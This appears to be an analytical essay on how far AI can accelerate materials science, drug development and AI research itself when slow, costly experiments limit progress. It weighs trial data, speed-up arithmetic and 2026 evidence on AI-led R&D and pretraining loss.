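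Autonomous laboratories have been more convincing when they measured the property they were meant to improve. In 2025 a group at MIT described CRESt, a system that searched for a better catalyst for a type of fuel cell. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests. Its best catalyst combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. It is much easier to judge whether a fuel cell produces more power than whether a powder contains a new crystal, and the power can be compared without knowing whether the catalyst's atoms are ordered.

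Such systems can also reduce the number of experiments needed. AutoBot, another robot at the Berkeley laboratory, searched more than 5,000 combinations of settings for the best conditions for making a light-sensitive film. It found good ones after trying about 1 per cent of them, which took a few weeks, compared with perhaps a year by hand. Similarly, in ARIA's invented worlds, choosing experiments well could make most of them, but not all, unnecessary.

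Kohli thinks designing materials to order entirely by computer is still a long way off. Du argues that science needs more of these laboratories because AI systems lack data about the physical world, and names two companies, Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, that are building them.

### Whether the data or the judge made the difference

Proteins had two advantages over materials. The first was more complete data. Evolution reuses a limited number of basic shapes, and most of them were probably in the Protein Data Bank by 2020. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors found the basic shape of every target. By contrast, the 48,000 stable materials GNoME started from are a tiny sample of the billions of chemically possible arrangements, and the most valuable new material might be unlike any of them.

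The second difference was how predictions were checked. Protein researchers accepted a measured structure as the right answer, and CASP withheld it until the predictions were submitted. GNoME checked its predictions by calculation, and the A-Lab used software that too easily accepted X-ray patterns as matches for the intended materials.

Protein design helps to separate the two explanations because it has the same rich data but often a less reliable check. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that its models had designed to bind to five targets. Specialised programs chose the amino acids and screened the designs before a laboratory tested them. ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that only 35 of the 322 designs that passed the screening, or 10.9 per cent, bound to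 their targets. So the programs were wrong about roughly nine in ten of the designs they passed, despite the data they were built on.

The models did much better when they redesigned parts of small antibodies already known to bind. Of 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) still bound to the target. The hardest question was whether that general shape could bind to that target at all, and an earlier measurement had already answered it. Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine, which must then work in patients.

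## Medicines: how far better thinking can replace trials

A molecule that binds to its target in a dish may still do nothing for a patient, or do harm. Regulators therefore require trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The trade association BIO and its partners analysed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

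| Stage | Share of drugs that passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.3 years |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 8 per cent, so about one in 13 drugs that enter trials is approved, after an average of 10.5 years.

### Why a drug's effect is hard to compute

A swallowed drug has to survive the gut and liver, reach the diseased tissue, bind to its target and avoid disrupting thousands of other proteins. Blocking the target then has to change the course of the disease, which it may not do because cells often have another way of doing the target's job. If a model predicted each of these five steps with 90 per cent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

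Patients also respond differently to the same drug. Codeine relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme turns some of it into morphine. Some people lack a working version of the enzyme and get little relief, while others make morphine so fast that a normal dose can be dangerous. Someone who knew everything about codeine would still need to know how well a patient's enzyme works to predict the effect of a dose.

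Many of the necessary measurements don't exist. Doctors can't repeatedly take lung samples from thousands of patients as their disease progresses, so most records compare diseased and healthy tissue at a single moment. If a protein is more abundant in diseased tissue, it may be causing the disease, resulting from it or helping to repair the damage. Blocking the protein would help in the first case, do little in the second and cause harm in the third. Telling these cases apart takes a trial of a drug that blocks the protein.

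### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years, and the approved drugs only slow the decline. Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, used one program to choose the target and another to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps. The first program ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers restricted it to one class of proteins and favoured novel targets. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

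The researchers had checked their method by training models on data from before a certain date and having them predict which targets drug companies took up later. This is a weak check, because companies often pursue targets that turn out to be useless. A model could predict companies' choices well without being able to predict what would help patients.

The second program designed molecules to fit TNIK, whose shape other laboratories had already measured with X-rays. Some of the first molecules bound tightly, but laboratory tests showed that they dissolved poorly, broke down quickly in liver extracts and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Further design work led to rentosertib. The team took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate drug, then tested its safety in 78 healthy people.

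Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the first trial in patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks and measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 who took the placebo. The other two groups took 30 milligrams once or twice a day. The lead investigator of the next trial, quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, sees a trend towards more benefit at higher doses.

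*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the gain of 98.4 millilitres exceeds the roughly 80 that would matter to a patient. But the drug's effect is the difference between the groups, which is about 119 millilitres, and its margin of error is roughly

√(87.5² + 95.9²) = 130

where 87.5 and 95.9 are half the widths of the two intervals. The true effect could therefore lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The main purpose of the trial was to test safety, and it was too small to establish a benefit.

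Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients (67 per cent) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88 per cent of those on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. If patients who were getting worse were more likely to leave, the average for those who stayed would look too good. The trial also included only people living in China and lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years.

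Ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for the same disease, shows why a larger trial is necessary. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, lung capacity held steady in those who took the drug and fell in those who took a placebo. In two later trials with about 1,300 patients, the drug did not slow the decline over a year.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. According to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. That is a small trial for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The Phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, a drug American regulators approved in October 2025, had 1,177 patients in 36 countries, according to the medical news site AJMC (2025).

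In *Springer Nature Communities' AI Meets IPF*, Insilico states that 22 sites enrolled the 71 patients in its earlier trial within nine months, starting in June 2023. At the same rate per site, the 47 centres in this trial would need about 19 months to enrol 320 patients. With a further year of treatment, the results would arrive in about spring 2029. The two trials in patients would then have spanned nearly six years, about four times as long as it took to find the target and design the drug.

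### Other AI-designed drugs

Buntz reports that AI-originated drugs have passed Phase 2 at about the same rate as conventional ones, which he puts at roughly 40 per cent. Early failures included a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis treatment from BenevolentAI. But in 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted only ten AI-originated drugs that had completed Phase 2, of which four had succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

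The same count put success in Phase 1 at 80 to 90 per cent, well above BIO's average of 52. If this holds up, AI may be better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at choosing targets that change the course of a disease. That would make sense, because laboratories can quickly measure whether a molecule dissolves or damages liver cells, and models can learn from the results. Data on which targets affect a disease accumulate much more slowly.

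The strongest success so far is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers used physics simulations and machine learning to find a molecule that blocks a protein called TYK2. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib had succeeded in Phase 3 trials. But regulators had already approved another drug that blocks TYK2, so earlier trials had shown that blocking it treats psoriasis, which was the hardest thing to establish.

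### A laboratory run by a model

Experiments outside the body are much easier to speed up. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a standard fluorescent protein with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for each batch of mixtures. The robots combined them, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each mixture glowed, which showed how much protein it had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

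After six rounds in six months, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. The project tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, although the paper's tally for the six rounds is 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates.

This system is far simpler than a patient but was still too complicated to work out in advance. *OpenAI's GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis (2026)* explains that small changes can matter a lot and that it isn't always obvious whether they will help or hurt. In the last round, for instance, a moderate amount of potassium phosphate gave good yields, but mixtures without it produced very little protein and mixtures with a lot of it produced almost none.

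GPT-5's stored knowledge did help. Before the researchers showed it the paper describing the previous record, GPT-5 suggested several cheap ingredients that had been important to that record. Grading by a model was less useful. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs, but the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Costs also kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

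The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it web access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

Other laboratories are building similar loops. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies yeast. Google has built another. Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that Google's system once seemed to have found a better molecule, but an experiment with a control showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the control, it would have kept basing new designs on the false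 result.

### The speed limit

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that tests in biomedicine, unlike those in mathematics, are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of research and planning and six years of trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take six years, so the speed-up is

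10 / 6 = 1.67

An AI only ten times as fast as people would cut the four years to 0.4 and give a speed-up of 10 / 6.4 = 1.56, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite a similar result for the whole economy from the economist Charles Jones. If mental work accounts for a third of output, automating all of it would raise output by only 50 per cent.

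Better thinking can also produce better candidates, which means fewer failed trials. For a company that tests one drug at a time,

average years per approved drug = (research years + trial years) / chance of approval

If each attempt takes ten years and one in ten succeeds, the company needs an average of 100 years per approved drug. Instant thinking reduces this to 60. If the AI's candidates also succeed 30 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 20, a fivefold improvement.

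This example exaggerates the gain, because most failed drugs never reach Phase 3 and so don't take the full six years. BIO's averages give a more realistic estimate. If failed trials last as long as successful ones, companies now spend about 61 years on trials and review for each approved drug. Doubling the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 would cut that to about 34.

Real companies test many drugs at once, so the improvement would mainly bring them more approvals from the same number of trials. A patient waiting for a particular drug would still wait six years, even if every candidate worked.

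Testing shows early signs of becoming the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. This fits the calculation, but a growing backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down. A larger backlog could even help if AI is good at picking the most promising hypotheses to test first.

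### Ways to replace a test

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the need for data "may indeed constrain how quickly AI can take various actions". They also list ways to get around slow tests, some of which would work better for drugs than others.

Sometimes old observations already contain the answer. People born with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, so there was evidence of what blocking PCSK9 would do before companies made drugs to block it. Eric Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence supports their target. A better reasoner could probably find more such evidence in existing records.

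Old records can also mislead. Women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease in these records than women who didn't, partly because they were already healthier. In a randomized trial reported in 2002, women assigned the most common hormone treatment had slightly more heart disease than those who weren't. A new molecule such as rentosertib has no records of human use before its first trial.

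Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest finding a faster test that is just as reliable. This has worked for HIV. Drugs lower the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and longer studies had shown that this drop predicts who stays healthy. The approach failed for some heart drugs in the 1980s. These drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death, so doctors expected them to save lives, but a randomised trial showed that two of them more than doubled the death rate. In both cases, people needed slow trials to learn whether they could trust the fast test.

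The Ginkgo project had a milder version of this problem. The robots tested mixtures in tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture than in a test tube. Of the six best recipes, the one with the lowest cost in test tubes made the least protein in the wells.

Another method is to run many fast but less reliable tests in parallel. This reduces random errors but not errors that all the tests share, just as a vote among models doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Ten thousand tests on mouse lungs would measure a drug's effect in mice very precisely, but the effect in humans could still be different.

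Combining several questions in one test is more promising. Five separate trials, each comparing one drug with a placebo, need ten groups of patients. A single trial in which all five drugs share a placebo group needs six, which is 40 per cent fewer. In 2020 British researchers compared several Covid-19 treatments with the same standard care, and within about 100 days found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. A more capable reasoner could interpret trials with more complicated designs, but a disease that takes a year to progress would still need a year of observation.

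Yudkowsky and Soares imagine faster equipment too, such as a single bacterium engineered to make all the drugs a researcher wants to test. Researchers would get the drugs sooner, but they would still have to wait to see what the drugs do in patients.

Their most radical suggestion is to skip the tests and build something that works whichever theory is true. Their example is the first GPS satellites, whose clocks could run with or without Einstein's correction. Doctors do something similar when they give a broad antibiotic before they know which bacterium is causing an infection, but they can do so because earlier trials have shown that it is safe. If a patient took ten untested drugs at once and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the drugs might also interact.

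Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can often shorten a process whose length looks fixed. They point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the final two years using better equipment. Covid-19 vaccines are a closer comparison. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. This was much faster than usual because governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the stages of testing, and the virus was so common that enough volunteers soon caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. But nearly all of the 11 months went on testing and production, so a faster designer could have saved two days at most.

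### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei also listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people take time to respond
- the need for data
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them hard to predict even with good data
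- constraints from people, including laws and ethics
- the laws of physics.

All but the last clearly affect drug trials. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that better predict what will happen in people.

The forecast implies a speed-up of about tenfold. In the example of the company that tests one drug at a time, instant thinking would speed up development by a factor of 1.67, so the success rate would also have to rise sixfold, from 10 per cent to 60, to reach tenfold. The record of AI-designed drugs does not yet show an improvement of that size. If trials take six years, a drug would also have to enter testing within four years to reach patients by the end of the decade.

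Amodei's reply is that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients. A standard approximation is

patients per group = 16 × (spread between patients / effect of the drug)²

Suppose yearly changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres. A trial would need about 294 patients per group to detect a drug that slows the decline by 70 millilitres, but about 73 per group for one that slows it by 140. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients by three-quarters, which could greatly shorten the 19 months or so that a trial like rentosertib's may need for enrolment.

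This is a good argument about testing whether a drug works, but it doesn't apply to finding rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is only a 7 per cent chance that even one case will appear in a trial that gives it to 73 people. About 3,000 people must take the drug to raise that chance to 95 per cent, however well it works.

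## AI research: experiments that run on computers

Most experiments in AI research are computations, so researchers rarely have to wait for patients, as they would in a clinical trial. But the research is still empirical, because nobody can prove in advance that one training method will work better than another. Researchers have to try both and compare the results.

Whether a training run counts as an external experiment is debatable. Its result follows from the program, the training text and some random choices, much as a theorem follows from axioms, so in principle someone could work it out. But the only known way to get the exact result is to do the calculations, which means running the experiment. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an extreme case in which there are unlimited AI researchers and some do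 all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so no one needs to run the network. But their thinking would also run on chips, far less efficiently than the network itself.

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. A small test can take hours and the largest training runs take months, but researchers don't have to wait for a disease to progress. A program can measure the result, for instance by counting how many test problems the new model solves. The main limit is how much computing power a company has.

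Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers who tried it only at the smaller size might reject it, and the larger test would take 100,000 times as much computation.

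### The argument that computing power limits progress

Some people expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, the better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. The main objection is that new ideas need testing and tests need computing power, so a huge number of researchers sharing very little of it would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

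Economists make this precise with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. Let L be research effort and K the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 today. A common formula is

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, and enough research effort can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing power limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are.

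With computing power fixed, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the research effort | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the same figure applied to researchers and computing power in AI research, even unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

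### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as prices changed.

The simpler model gave σ = 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending grew, which is what happens when one input can replace the other.

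The second model replaced computing power with the number of "near-frontier" experiments a company could run, meaning tests close in size to its largest models. It gave σ = −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments. The result reversed because the largest models grew so quickly. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 1,000 times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times more. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers were a poor substitute for them.

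The likelihood of an explosion depends heavily on which model is right. If σ is 2.58, an explosion is plausible, though it could still die out if new ideas become harder to find too quickly. If σ is near zero, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

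Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies had used for research. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second model defines the number of near-frontier experiments by this same ratio, so the number could not vary in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model has better data but does not account for the possibility that larger models need larger tests. Taking the size of the largest models into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first model were correct.

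### Davidson's replies

Davidson's first article, published four months before these estimates, already answered the argument about near-frontier experiments. Davidson points out that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that the company will also want to build more capable models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller tests. Also, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly.

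This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about the exact value, because companies were also hiring more researchers. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may also have come from larger training runs, since many new designs help more at larger scales.

Davidson's 2026 article tries to judge how much this matters, again with invented numbers. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The new algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. But computing power would hardly grow during a software explosion, so the algorithms should be compared at the 2025 training size. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match what the new ones achieve with 10²⁵, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at that size. The correction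 is modest in this example, but only the companies have the real numbers, which Davidson asks them to publish.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply. They typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change the ratio of research effort to computing power by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best researcher would make progress six times as fast.

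Finally, Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, because unlimited researchers could design better tests, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. From this, Davidson guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1. In the table, results across that range differ little at 10 times the research effort and by a factor of three at 1,000 times, but enormously beyond that. Davidson therefore expects computing power to be a serious limit only in the later stages, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year. The range for σ comes from intuitions about the maximum speed, so someone with different intuitions could reasonably reject it.

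Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but does not model limits on the computing power available for experiments and training, which it leaves to future research.

### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the estimate has the usual weaknesses of self-grading. It also doesn't measure how fast the work went. By the same arithmetic as for drug development, doing 26 per cent of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast.

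*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an outside non-profit evaluator, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no sign yet of a bottleneck. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

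*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents were not yet good enough.

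Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress. It attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may refer to different periods, or AI may have contributed a lot while further progress became harder. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

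None of these reports shows what would happen with a fixed supply of computing power. To find out, a company would have to greatly increase its AI research effort while keeping its computing power for experiments constant.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

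loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent, the loss would be 0.92, and at 50 per cent it would be 0.69. Perplexity is another way to express the loss.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, because they can't have memorised it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further big changes in capability at a loss of around 0.7.

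In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

AI researchers may have caused this sudden change, but there are other explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it finally succeeded, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports that the test used a small amount of text, and that the researcher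 Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to agree limits on how fast AI advances. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of ability. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on loss would push companies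 towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar gap in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a mismatch in the other direction, in which OpenAI's loss changed suddenly but general indexes of ability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long answers, which a test of predicting one token at a time does not measure.

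### Whether a better score means better science

Average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of scientific skill. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on difficult scientific reasoning, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 90 per cent instead of 10. Its loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002, which is a hundredth of OpenAI's improvement in each of its slow years. A model could reduce its loss much more by learning a company's programming habits, without getting any better at science.

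Benchmarks measure useful skills more directly, but mostly where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That could mean recent training helps less when trials are scarce, as they are in most sciences. But with only about a year of earlier data for comparison, a real acceleration might not have shown up.

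Loss can also fall without anyone learning something new about nature. A company can lower it by adding text, which gives its model more recorded data, or by finding a better algorithm, which lets the model extract more from the same text, including obscure facts that an earlier model missed. Either way, the model knows more about the world, but only things that people had already observed. The company's experiments produce new knowledge about which training methods work, but not about lungs or superconductors.

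A model's loss has a lower limit for the same reason. Suppose the reports of many unpublished drug trials each end with "worked" or "failed", and all the existing evidence makes the two outcomes equally likely. No model could get its average loss on that word below ln 2, or about 0.69, without seeing the results.

A model that used data better could still make science much faster, because it would be better at choosing experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Picking the next step is closer to a scientist's work than predicting text is, and some of the skill might carry over to biology. Testing it there would be slower, because AI researchers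 can often try both steps within days, while biologists might need months to find out which was better.
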